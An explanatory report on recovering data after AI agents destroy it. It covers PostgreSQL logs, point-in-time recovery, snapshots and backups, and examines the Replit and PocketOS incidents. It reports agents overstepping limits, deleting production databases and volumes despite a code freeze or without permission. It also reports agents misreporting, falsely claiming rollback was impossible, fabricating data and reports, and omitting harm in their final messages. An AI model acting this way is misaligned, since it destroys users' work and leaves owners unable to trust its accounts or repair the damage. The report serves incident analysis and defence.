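# Recovering the true state of databases and file systems after destructive agent actions

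## What databases, file systems and agents record about a change

Data recovery means retrieving information that a deletion, an overwrite or a fault has removed from a computer system. Database administrators and forensic examiners developed most of its methods long before language models existed. These methods are now also used to repair damage by AI agents, which companies give access to live databases and disks. An agent can destroy data and then wrongly describe what it did and what can be recovered. In the Replit incident of July 2025, the agent said a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

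Repairing such damage requires knowing the true state of the data: what it was before the action, what the action changed, and what it is now. Databases, file systems and hosting providers keep traces of all three, often only to recover from a crash. The agent's description of the change is produced quite differently.

### What an agent leaves behind

An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by running commands or calling tools, in these cases with write access to data. The model produces only text, so it relies on a surrounding program, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the "agent harness", to act on that text. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as to delete a file or run a database command, the harness executes it and returns the output to the model. Each such request is a tool call. After reading the output, the model may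 make more calls, and the process repeats until the model stops making requests or the harness stops it.

The harness stores all this as it happens. *Wink* (2026), a paper on correcting coding agents in the middle of a task, describes the stored sequence as a user message, an agent message, an action and an observation, then the next agent message, and so on. In this report, "transcript" means only the commands and their outputs. Anthropic uses the word for the whole exchange, including the agent's prose, but keeping the two separate helps with recovery. The agent's account is whatever it writes, during the task or after it, about what it did and what is recoverable.

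The model writes an agent's closing report, but not the log of executed calls. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two in 5,851 recorded coding sessions. The average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session, partly because a report is a summary. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Some claims were unsupported, though. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository (uploaded them to the shared copy of the code), but its log showed file reads, three writes and a status check, and no push. The further an agent had departed from the steps it announced, the more its report resembled those steps. So if an agent announced that it would back up a table before changing it, a later mention of the backup is weak evidence that a backup exists.

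*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 sampled reports (37.24%). The paper presents this figure as a description of its sample, not as a rate for all agents. Most such errors concern the agent's own work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failed delegation, counts 679 cases in which an agent misdescribed its actions and 213 in which it misdescribed its environment. Users can only complain about a misdescribed database after inspecting it, so 213 may well be an undercount.

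An environment record is a trace of a change that the database, file system, version-control system or hosting provider keeps, as opposed to the agent's own report. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". Someone has to check the SQL database to find out whether the reservation exists. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) ran such checks at scale on simulated customer-service tasks, using a program to compare the final state of the environment with the state the task required. Among the failed runs, the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action in 45% of the airline cases and 47% of the retail cases. The figure was 3% in the telecom cases, where an independent simulated user could check the state. Advani also had five other language models read the runs to identify the false successes. None scored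 above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a second model's reading of the conversation is a poor substitute for querying the database.

The transcript is better evidence than the agent's account, but it covers only what passed through the harness and may miss deletions made by a script the agent started. *AgentSight* (2025), which describes a monitoring tool, explains that traces of the agent's application miss actions outside its process, while traces of operating-system calls capture those actions without the intent. Genuine output can also refer to something other than what the agent claims. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 disputed claims unresolved because the surviving records did not establish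 the state of the work at the time.

### How a database records a change

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as a customer or an order, and each column holds one attribute. Programs, people and agents change the rows with commands in the SQL language. INSERT adds rows, UPDATE alters them, and DELETE removes them. The examples below come from PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database.

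Databases group changes into transactions. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* defines a transaction as a bundle of steps that forms one all-or-nothing operation, whose intermediate states are invisible to everyone else. A transaction ends with either a commit, which makes its changes permanent, or a rollback, which discards them. The documentation of Appwrite, a platform for application back ends, gives an example in which a user opens a transaction, deletes both rows of a table and counts zero rows. Only that user's connection sees the empty table, and after a rollback the user counts two rows again.

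This matters for reading a transcript. A DELETE followed by a count of zero looks like a catastrophe, and if no commit followed, nothing happened. The reverse error is just as easy, because many database clients commit each statement automatically unless told otherwise, and then a stray DELETE is permanent at once. (Hosting platforms also use "rollback" for returning a whole project to an earlier saved state. The Replit rollback was of that kind, and it can work long after a commit.)

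A database stores its tables on disk in data files, which are divided into pages. A single transaction may change many scattered pages. Writing them all to disk at every commit would be slow, and a power cut halfway through would leave the files with only some of the transaction's changes. So the database first appends a description of the change to one ordered file, the write-ahead log (WAL). Once that description is in permanent storage, the database can update the data files later. Crunchy Data's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* explains that after a crash, the database goes through the log and redoes any changes that had not reached the data pages.

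PostgreSQL keeps a log for crash safety, and this log also records the changes made by destructive commands. According to training material from Postgres Pro, a PostgreSQL vendor, the log records changes to table and index pages, commits and aborts, and the creation and deletion of files. It leaves out changes to temporary tables and tables declared "unlogged". A mass deletion in an ordinary table therefore adds entries to the end of the log, and the earlier entries remain until the database recycles the space. The section on reading the log describes the format of a single entry.

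### An older copy plus the changes since

Take a full copy of the database from some earlier time t₀ and apply to it, in order, every change committed between t₀ and a later time t. The result is the database as it stood at t. In symbols, with S for the state and c₁ to cₙ for the changes:

S(t) = cₙ(… c₂(c₁(S(t₀))) …)

Suppose a shop keeps its stock in a table of five rows and copies the whole table at 09:00. At 09:12 someone buys two chairs. At 09:30 an employee adds a new product. At 09:47 an agent, meaning to remove one test row, runs a DELETE without a condition.

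| Row | Product | Copy of 09:00 | After 09:12 | After 09:30 | After 09:47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp | 40 | 40 | 40 | no row |
| 2 | Chair | 12 | 10 | 10 | no row |
| 3 | Desk | 7 | 7 | 7 | no row |
| 4 | Shelf | 25 | 25 | 25 | no row |
| 5 | Rug | 9 | 9 | 9 | no row |
| 6 | Mirror | no row | no row | 15 | no row |

At 10:00 the live table is empty. The copy alone shows too many chairs and no mirrors. The log alone is not enough either. The lamp count of 40 had not changed since 09:00, so it may appear only in the copy, and a log entry for a deletion may identify the deleted row without recording its contents. The copy and the log together give all six rows as they were at 09:46.

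Replaying the log to its end would delete everything again, so the person doing the recovery has to stop just before the damage. PostgreSQL's manual page *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how to restore a full copy, replay the log and stop at any point after the copy was complete. The log must have no gaps from the start of the copy onward. If the entry for 09:12 is missing, the replay cannot skip it and continue from 09:30. The method also rebuilds the whole cluster, meaning all the databases that one server runs, and cannot rebuild a single table by itself.

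### What happens to a deleted file

Linux and similar systems store a file's name, metadata and contents separately. A directory is a list of names, each of which points to a small structure called an inode. The inode holds the metadata, including the file's size, owner, permissions, times of change, and the location of the disk blocks that hold its contents.

Deleting a file normally removes its name first. Once no other name or running program refers to the inode, the file system marks the inode and its blocks as free. It usually does not wipe the blocks, so the old bytes stay on the disk until a later write reuses the space, which can take a second or a month, though many solid-state drives clear freed blocks on their own. An overwrite is harder to spot because the name is still there and a directory listing looks normal. The new contents may also occupy the same blocks that held the old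 ones.

Many file systems keep a journal, a short log that serves the same purpose as a database's log. In common configurations, the journal records metadata but not file contents, and the file system soon reuses its space. Restoring an earlier copy and replaying the log therefore seldom works for ordinary files, and recovery depends on finding a copy of the file or the freed blocks that held it. Database tables are also stored in files. When someone drops a table, the database deletes its files, so an investigator may find traces in both the database and the file system.

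### Backups, snapshots, logs and version histories

People use these words loosely, and the differences decide which part of the true state a record can show.

A backup is a separate copy of the data from one moment. It shows what existed when the copy was made, before the action, but doesn't record the action itself. A snapshot is a read-only image of a volume, file system or database at one moment. It provides the same information, but usually shares unchanged blocks with the live data. This sharing lets a snapshot be created quickly and take up little space, but losing the underlying storage can destroy both the snapshot and the live data. Backups can be lost the same way if they are stored with the live data. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running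 Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the newer backups were on the same volume.

A log records what happened, in what order and usually when. It contains only fragments of the earlier state, but it can be applied to a copy of the data to reconstruct the state at any moment the log covers.

A version history is a series of saved states, with a note of who saved each one and when. The best-known example is Git, which most programmers use for their code. It can show earlier versions and the net change between any two of them. It has no record of files that were never saved to it, or of edits that were made and then undone or overwritten between two saves. Git calls each saved version a commit, which is unrelated to the commit of a database transaction.

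The live system is the only source for its present state. An investigator has to query the database, list the files and record when they did so, because the application may still be writing to them.

Systems keep all these records, including logs, snapshots and deleted objects, only for a limited time called the retention window. PostgreSQL normally splits its log into 16-megabyte files and, unless an administrator has set up an archive, reuses them once they are no longer needed for crash recovery. On a busy server, it can reuse them while people are still discussing what the agent wrote.

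### The questions to answer

An investigator has to establish what existed, what changed, when and in which session it changed, and what can still be recovered. Copies of the data show what existed, with help from the catalog (the tables in which a database describes its own tables and columns). Logs show what changed and when, but before relying on the times, the investigator has to check whether the agent's transcript and the database use the same clock and time zone.

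The session that made a change, meaning one connection to the database or one run of an agent, is harder to identify. A database log records which transaction made the change but not which agent, and an application, a colleague and an agent may all use the same password. Tracing the change to an agent is harder still when the agent writes a script that a scheduler runs at night. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tracing methods fail on such delayed actions, and proposes labels inside the operating system's kernel that follow an agent's request through processes and files. Unless such labels were in place before the change, the investigator has to match times, credentials and commands by hand.

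A command may have no undo, but a copy of everything it deleted can still exist in a snapshot or in blocks that haven't been reused. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, describes destructive operations as irreversible commands that permanently delete user data, which can mislead readers about what is recoverable. An agent's statement that the data is permanently gone may be based only on the command's output, and only a search for surviving copies can test it.

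## The Replit case of July 2025: a rollback the agent called impossible

Replit is a platform where people build and host web applications by telling an agent what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts and posted about the work on X as he went. The Stack points out that he did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Public knowledge of the deletion therefore comes from his posts, his screenshots of the agent's messages, a later article on SaaStr's site and some short statements from Replit.

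### The incident by date

Lemkin started posting on 11 July, according to Gizmodo, and gave himself 30 days to build a working app. By the fourth day the agent was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs. But in a 17 July post, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. By then he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan.

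On 18 July he complained that the agent had been lying all day and covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. When he later returned to the project, he found the database empty, although he had declared a code freeze under which the agent was to change nothing without his permission. In his first post about the loss, he wrote that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session.

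The SaaStr article puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, but gives no source for either count. If the numbers came from the agent's messages, they need checking like everything else it wrote. The agent could reach this data from a development session because the development version of the app and the live site shared a database, which the SaaStr team had not realised.

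When questioned, the agent admitted to running a database command without permission. It also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases, and that recovery was impossible because it had "destroyed all database versions".

In a post that The Register dates to 19 July, Lemkin reported that he had tried the rollback and it had worked after all. (LatestLY's copy of the post is dated 18 July, perhaps because of time zones.) Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered it manually. Fast Company credited Replit, according to a passage quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit's spokesperson Patrick Purvis credited the platform's checkpoints, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). None of these accounts identifies the checkpoint or gives a row count from the restored database.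 There is good evidence that the rollback worked, but only general statements support the claim that all the data was recovered.

On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, posted that an agent in development had deleted production data, and called this unacceptable. NDTV quotes him promising a refund and a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit does not appear to have published a post-mortem. The closest substitute is Fast Company's interview with Masad. The Spanish post reproduces its opening paragraphs, which describe the freeze and the erased records but do not name the command that erased them. Also on 20 July, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze. He posted that there was no way to enforce one, and the agent broke it seconds later.

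### Why the rollback could work

On 15 May 2025, two months before the incident, Replit launched App History, a timeline of an app's earlier versions. Its entries were agent checkpoints, which Replit saved at moments such as when a feature was completed. Each checkpoint covered the database as well as the code.

Neon, which hosted the databases, explained the mechanism at the launch. Replit's agent set up a PostgreSQL database with Neon for each app that needed to store data, and Neon kept a history of all data changes, typically for up to 7 days. A checkpoint tied a saved version of the code to a moment in that history. To roll back, Replit had Neon create a branch, a separate version of the database as it stood at the checkpoint's timestamp, and made that branch the live database. Lemkin had used the database within Replit, so his records very probably came back this way.

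An agent with a password to a Neon database can delete every row in it, but the rows remain in Neon's history, which an ordinary database connection cannot erase. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compare the Replit case with two from 2026 and find that each time "the data was saved by a layer the agent could not reach".

In the two later cases, the agents deleted backups as well as data. An agent working for DataTalks.Club ran `terraform destroy`, which removes a whole set of cloud resources, and deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff found an internal snapshot, and the data was restored a day later. At PocketOS, where the newer backups were on the deleted volume, the hosting provider restored the data from its own backups. In these cases, a claim that all versions were gone would have been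 nearly true as far as the customers could see. The command that the Replit agent confessed to running could not delete backups in this way.

Replit's quick-start guide at the time, quoted by The Stack, also stated that a rollback discarded everything after the chosen checkpoint, including database changes and the agent's conversation context. SaaStr's article reports that the agent had no access to this documentation.

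On those terms, a rollback removed any legitimate work done since the checkpoint. It also reset the agent's memory to that moment, so the agent would have had no record of the deletion if questioned afterwards. Lemkin's screenshots were outside the platform and survived.

The 7-day limit made the agent's mistake especially risky. If Lemkin had believed the agent and left the project alone for a week or so, Neon could have discarded the history he needed, making the rollback impossible.

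### Did the confessed command delete the data?

80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's first explanation: the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in, the database now appeared empty, and something must have cleared it in between. In a later message, the agent admitted that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. It said it had panicked when it saw that the database appeared empty, and had thought the command was safe because a tool called Drizzle had reported "No changes detected".

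According to that message, the database looked empty before the command ran. If it really was empty by then, the command cannot have emptied it.

Drizzle is a library that lets programmers work with a database from their application code, and its `push` command brings the structure of the database into line with that code. Drizzle documents the steps:

1. The command reads the project's schema files, which declare the tables and columns that should exist.
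2. It reads the structure of the actual database.
3. From the differences between the two, it generates SQL statements.
4. It applies those statements to the database.

Given these steps, the message "No changes detected" almost certainly means that the two structures matched, so the third step produced no statements and the fourth had nothing to apply. Drizzle's page on `push` does not explain the message itself.

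The comparison covers tables and columns, not the rows in them. Drizzle would report no changes to the `executives` table whether it held 1,206 rows or none. If tables had been missing, Drizzle would have generated CREATE TABLE statements, as it does in the documentation's example of a push to a database without any tables. So if the message was genuine, the tables still existed when Drizzle ran the comparison, with or without their rows. The agent's reasoning on this point was sound, since a push that finds no changes is harmless, and it is odd that the agent later concluded it had been "completely wrong".

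So if the message was real and came from the run to which the agent confessed, that run changed nothing, and something else removed the rows. The message could also have come from an earlier run. If someone edited the schema files in between, the next push might well have dropped a table, and Drizzle has a `force` option that accepts data-losing statements without asking. Or the first queries came back empty for some unrelated reason, such as a bug in the app, and a different command did the damage afterwards. (In another message the agent admitted to running "database commands", in the plural.)

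Finally, the agent may have made the message up. The wording matches real Drizzle output, but a language model that has seen enough code can reproduce such a line without running anything. The admission is also less reliable because it came "when pushed", according to Tom's Hardware, and language models often agree with a user who accuses them.

The transcript would show whether the message was real, and Neon's history would show whether the data disappeared when the command ran. Someone with access could have created one branch from just before the command and another from just after it, then counted the rows in both. If the first branch was already empty, the command did not cause the loss. If the first had 1,206 executives and the second had none, then either the command or something running at the same moment caused it. `npm run db:push` is a shortcut defined in the project's `package.json`,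 so that day's version of the file would show whether the shortcut did anything besides start Drizzle. No public account reports any of these checks.

Researchers who needed a definite mechanism have had to assume one. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) represents the event as a DROP DATABASE command, which removes a database entirely. The paper says its file on the incident is a reconstruction from public reporting, "not a primary trace export", with placeholder timestamps. A dropped database would also be hard to reconcile with "No changes detected".

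Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) turned the case into an experiment in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their agent works under a code freeze on a demo application whose executive search is broken. The project's README file states that preview, test and production share one database, and the test setup recreates the `executives` table there. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 production records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. In a control version, where the tests used a temporary database, the records survived in all 15 sessions.

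This is good evidence that a shared database can turn a routine step into a mass deletion, but much weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin, because Wang and colleagues reconstruct the mechanism when a report doesn't give one. Their version fits the strange order in the confession. A test run that had recreated the tables would leave them empty but with the right columns, so the agent's next queries would return nothing and a push would find no changes. The Register also reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. But nobody has published a record of a test run at the relevant time.

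The result also depends on the software around the model. Wang and colleagues ran the same scenario with two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, in three sessions each. Neither deleted anything, and both asked for permission because of the freeze.

### What else the agent claimed

The successful rollback disproved the claim that all database versions were gone, which some news outlets had already reported as fact. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the agent's "own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion", but it based this on screenshots Lemkin had shared, which showed the agent's account rather than a log.

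According to Fortune, the agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". Lemkin had been posting about the project for about a week, and he had worked on it for nine days, according to SaaStr's article. The contact data may have been older than the app, but "months" does not match the time spent on the project. 80 Level still repeated the claim as a description of Lemkin's efforts.

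Anyone with access to the project could easily verify two parts of the confession. The agent said it had violated a directive in `replit.md` that forbade further changes without explicit permission. An earlier version of that file would show the directive's wording and when it was added. The agent also said that Lemkin had immediately told it to stop, and the stored conversation would show whether he did so before or after the command finished.

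By contrast, no database or file system keeps a trace that could confirm the agent's statement that it "panicked." The same is true of the severity score the agent gave its own conduct when Lemkin asked for one on a 100-point scale. That score doesn't measure how many rows were missing.

### The 4,000 invented people

Lemkin also said the agent had created a 4,000-record database of fictional people. The Register lists this among "other errors" he described in a LinkedIn video and does not connect it to the deletion. The Register also places his 18 July complaint about fake data before his discovery of the empty database.

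Many retellings merge the deletion and the fabrication of records into a cover-up. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring losses that involve AI, describes the 4,000 fabricated records as apparently part of the same incident, created in operations that "appear to have masked the deletion". SaaStr's article accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done but doesn't mention the fabricated records.

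The cover-up version is hard to reconcile with the fact that Lemkin found the database empty and the agent first reported it as empty. Thousands of fictional people in the same tables would have made it look full. They could have been in a different table, or the agent could have added them after Lemkin noticed the loss, so the question is open. But nothing published supports the cover-up version over the simpler explanation that the deletion and the fictional people were two separate faults. Neon's history could have helped here too, because someone could have opened the checkpoints one by one to find the first that contained the fictional people.

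If the agent invented the records before the checkpoint that Lemkin used, the rollback restored them along with the real ones, and someone then had to separate the two.

It is also unclear what Lemkin was forbidding in the eleven warnings he says he gave in capital letters. SaaStr's article ties them to the code freeze. In The Register, his remark about them comes straight after the mention of the fictional database, so he may have been telling the agent not to invent data. The insurance paper lists the records a claim would need to clear up such points: the retained prompts, execution traces, database operations, rollback state, agent outputs and human approvals. Of these, the public has a selection of the agent's outputs and very little else.

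### Deception, ignorance or an unread manual

SaaStr's article treats the false answer about recovery as at least partly deception, under the heading "AI Deception and Hallucination". Lemkin's earlier complaints give this view some support, since he had already accused the agent of producing fake reports and lying about a unit test. But to deceive him about the rollback, the agent would have needed some reason to think the rollback worked, and the same article reports that the agent could not consult the relevant documentation.

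Replit said that the agent did not know a rollback was possible. Purvis told IT Brew that it had "hallucinated", or made a baseless false statement, and that Replit had fixed this by making the agent search the documentation. The Stack identifies the models that Lemkin used as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their training data probably contained little or nothing about App History, which was only two months old. But ignorance does not fully explain the agent's answer, because an agent that lacked the information could have said so, and this one asserted that it had destroyed every version. Replit also had a commercial interest in naming a cause that it could fix quickly. Fortune left open whether the agent fabricated its answer or was unaware of the options.

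False accounts of this kind are common in the replications by Wang and colleagues, which cover 96 incidents. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Often the agents seem not to have noticed the danger. A third model judged the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions with two of the models and found none in which the agent had named the hazard before acting. An agent that never recognised a deletion will leave it out of its report without intending to hide it. The Replit agent, however, did eventually admit to a deletion, and it also made an error about the rollback.

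The Stack criticized Lemkin more harshly, because the quick-start guide was public and he relied on a language model's answer instead of reading it. Lemkin partly agreed afterwards, telling Fortune that if he had known then what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's claim and found out that it was wrong.

The manual was less clear than this criticism implies. The passage that The Stack quotes ends by describing the rollback as affecting the "entire development environment". Lemkin's team had not known that development and production shared a database, and a user who thought he had lost separate production data could easily read that sentence as excluding it. He would also have had to distrust Replit's agent about Replit's own product. If Replit kept the transcript, it would show whether the agent looked anything up before answering, which would at least narrow down the second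 explanation.

### How the right answer has changed since

The main change, which Masad announced in his post of 20 July, was that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. According to SaaStr's article, each app now gets one of each, and the agent works only on the development database by default. Replit also announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code, and gave the agent access to the documentation.

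The agent was wrong to call a rollback impossible. In July 2025 a checkpoint rollback could restore Lemkin's live data because that data was in the same database as his development work. Replit has since separated development and production databases, and a checkpoint rollback never affects the production database, according to Replit's current page on restoring databases.

| | July 2025, Lemkin's app | Current documentation |
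|---|---|---|
| Location of the live data | Shared with development | Separate production database |
| Checkpoint rollback restores development data | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint rollback restores live data | Yes | No |
| Way to restore live data | Checkpoint rollback, within about 7 days | PITR, by default within 7 days, or a daily backup |

A checkpoint rollback on Replit today cannot restore production data, but an agent that concluded from this that the data was lost would be wrong. Point-in-time recovery (PITR) can return the production database to any second within its window, if the app's settings allow it. Owners can shorten the window to as little as 6 hours or turn PITR off, and on the more expensive plans they can extend the window to 28 days. Daily backups exist only if someone has switched them on. A production restore also replaces the live data, and Replit warns that the user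 can afterwards restore to a still earlier point but not to a later one.

Replit's documentation is inconsistent even about whether a rollback restores the development database. According to the page on restoring databases, a rollback returns the files, the development database and the agent's memory to the checkpoint together. According to the page on checkpoints, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects "Database" under the additional options. An agent that searches the documentation could find either page. The confirmation dialog is the better guide because it lists what the rollback will affect.

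## Stopping further loss and finding the copies that survive

Lemkin's data survived in history that Neon kept for about a week. Other traces last only minutes. The first job after a destructive action is therefore to preserve whatever is left, before restoring anything.

### The first hour

The owner first has to cut off the agent by revoking every key that its machine could read, including forgotten ones in old configuration files. Closing the agent's window is not enough, because scripts it started may still be running and it may hold credentials that nobody meant to give it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent in his case found its access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage.

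Changing a password in PostgreSQL does not disconnect anyone, so an administrator also has to end the agent's open sessions. Ending a session occasionally undoes the damage, because PostgreSQL then rolls back any DELETE the agent had not committed. If a program still has a deleted file open, however, pausing the program is safer than killing it, because killing it lets the file system free the file's contents.

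Next, the application has to stop writing, because every write can overwrite freed disk space and log files that still hold the old data. A business that cannot stop can leave the damaged database alone and send new records to a separate, empty one, but the two are then easy to confuse. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, set up an empty database while he waited for his data. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes taking care afterwards not to delete the wrong one.

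The agent should not repair its own damage. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, argues in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and can make things worse. He gives no figures, and Railway had reason to direct attention to the agent. But even a careful agent can do harm, because restore commands can also delete data. According to Railway's documentation, restoring a volume backup keeps the damaged volume but removes every backup newer than the one restored, so an agent that tried the oldest backup first would lose the rest. Switching off Railway's point-in-time recovery on a single-server database also deletes the log archive, unless someone removes the deletion step before applying the change.

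An honest report from the agent is not a reason to let it continue. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, came back from lunch to a note from Claude, Anthropic's model, admitting that it had deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, Claude then asked whether it should retry the recovery from Dropbox through his browser. Dropbox still had the files, but the agent was offering to work on what may have been the only copy.

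Responders should copy the transcript to another machine before they question the agent further or roll anything back. The transcript often holds some of the lost data, because it includes file contents that the agent read or wrote. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, had no daily backup when Claude deleted his home directory while testing safeguards against such deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he recovered most of his data from Git, the package manager Nix, session logs and similar sources.

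The last step before a restore is a snapshot of the damaged state, because even an empty database can be the best copy left. In a Railway support thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a customer's restores kept producing an empty database. Railway's staff eventually found that the deletion was older than the oldest backup, so every backup held an empty database. They rebuilt the records from the deleted data itself.

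The snapshot has to be an image of the whole disk or a copy of the database's data directory, including the log. A normal export is not enough, because PostgreSQL's export tool copies only the rows that a query can still return. It is best to secure the log files before anyone restarts the server, because a restart can recycle the old ones.

### Evidence that expires

An administrator can suspend most of the routine processes that clear out old data, which protects only what they have not yet removed.

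| Process | What it removes | How to suspend it |
|---|---|---|
| Log recycling in PostgreSQL | Older log files | Copy the `pg_wal` directory, then create a replication slot that reserves the log |
| Vacuum in PostgreSQL | Deleted rows that are still in the data files | Set `autovacuum` to off, reload the configuration and cancel any vacuum already running |
| Snapshot expiry | Backups and snapshots past their retention window | Copy them to a manual snapshot, lengthen the window or ask the provider for a hold |
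| Git pruning | Saved contents that no branch or other reference leads to | Copy the whole `.git` directory, set `gc.auto` to 0 and `gc.pruneExpire` to `never` |
| TRIM on solid-state disks | The contents of freed blocks | Stop the `fstrim` timer and remount without `discard`, or detach the disk |

When PostgreSQL executes a DELETE, it marks the rows as dead and leaves their space for vacuum to reclaim, which can happen very quickly. With default settings, autovacuum checks tables about once a minute and vacuums any table whose dead rows exceed 50 plus a fifth of its rows. For a table of 1,206 rows, like the one Lemkin lost, the threshold is about 291 dead rows, so a mass deletion passes it at once. If the table is now empty, vacuum can also shrink its file to nothing and return the space to the operating system. Even a SELECT can clear dead rows from a nearly full page, so it is better to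 run exploratory queries on the copy.

The replication slot in the table needs monitoring because it can fill the disk, which would stop the database. The slot marks the position in the log from which another server would read, and PostgreSQL keeps the log files from that point onward even if no such server exists. The log then grows until someone removes the slot.

The operating system uses TRIM to tell the drive which blocks are no longer needed. Many systems run it once a week, which leaves some time to suspend the next run. If a system runs it at every deletion, there is no scheduled run to suspend, and recovery depends on finding other copies.

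Hosting providers set deadlines that customers often learn about only after a loss. In *Backups tab restore control broken (React #421)*, a Railway customer, dhconn, reported that the restore button did not work. Railway had taken a snapshot on its own before a security patch and would keep it for 30 days, but it restored volume backups only for customers on a more expensive plan. In another thread, *Production Data Loss*, Railway's staff explained that a deleted volume can be recovered for 48 hours through a link sent by e-mail, but that a wiped volume has no such grace period. The account owner's inbox is worth checking early, and the broken project is worth keeping because Railway can restore backups only to the project and environment they came from.

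### Testing a claim that nothing survives

To test such a claim, the owner lists every place that may hold a copy and checks whether the agent could have reached each one with its credentials, including any it found on its own.

| Copy | Could the agent's credentials have reached it? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-held backups | Normally not | The customer cannot see them either and has to ask |
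| Replicas | They need not have: replication passes the deletion on | Useful only if the replica lags behind |
| Log archives | With a database password, normally not; with a hosting token, often | Need an older full copy to start from |
| Exports | Yes, if they are on the same disk or in the same storage account | Often partial and out of date |
| Staging copies | Usually, because staging tends to share an account with production | May contain altered or old data |
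| Caches and search indexes | Often, because project files contain their passwords | Hold fragments and may expire within minutes |
| Payment and e-mail records | Only if the agent had keys to those services | Cover only what the business sent there |

Replicas are the most misleading place to look for a surviving copy. A replica protects against a broken machine, but it normally repeats a deletion within seconds. An administrator can set a replica to lag by an hour, for example, which leaves an hour to stop it before it applies the deletion. Replication between regions did not protect a 124-billion-dollar Australian fund when Google Cloud deleted its systems in 2024. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) credits the fund's survival to a backup with another company.

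A staging copy is easy to overlook. In January 2017 GitLab, which hosts code for other companies, lost its production database during an engineer's repair work, with no agent involved. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) describes how GitLab recovered from a staging snapshot made six hours earlier. Because several of GitLab's backup systems turned out to be unusable, an inventory of surviving copies has to record whether someone has opened each one and counted what is in it.

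Local Git history can disappear along with the files. In TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a coding agent cleaning up a test folder followed links out of it and deleted 48,218 live files. It also destroyed the file contents stored in the local Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore them. A copy on a remote server would have survived that cleanup.

Support's first answer about provider-held backups may be wrong. On 14 April 2026 a Railway customer who had overwritten three months of data asked whether any infrastructure-level copy existed, and Railway's automated support account answered that there were none beyond the backups that customers configure (*Volume accidentally overwritten*, 2026). Two weeks later Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not the customer has configured any. A customer should ask a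 person at the provider whether any copy from before the loss exists, and give the volume's identifier and the time of the loss in UTC.

### PocketOS: nine seconds and two restores

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent running in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It encountered a credential mismatch and, without asking, decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. The deletion took one `volumeDelete` request to Railway's programming interface (API) and, according to Crane, nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and the backups listed for it disappeared too. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the API carried them out immediately.

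When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. It also called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from calendars, confirmation e-mails and Stripe payment records. Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

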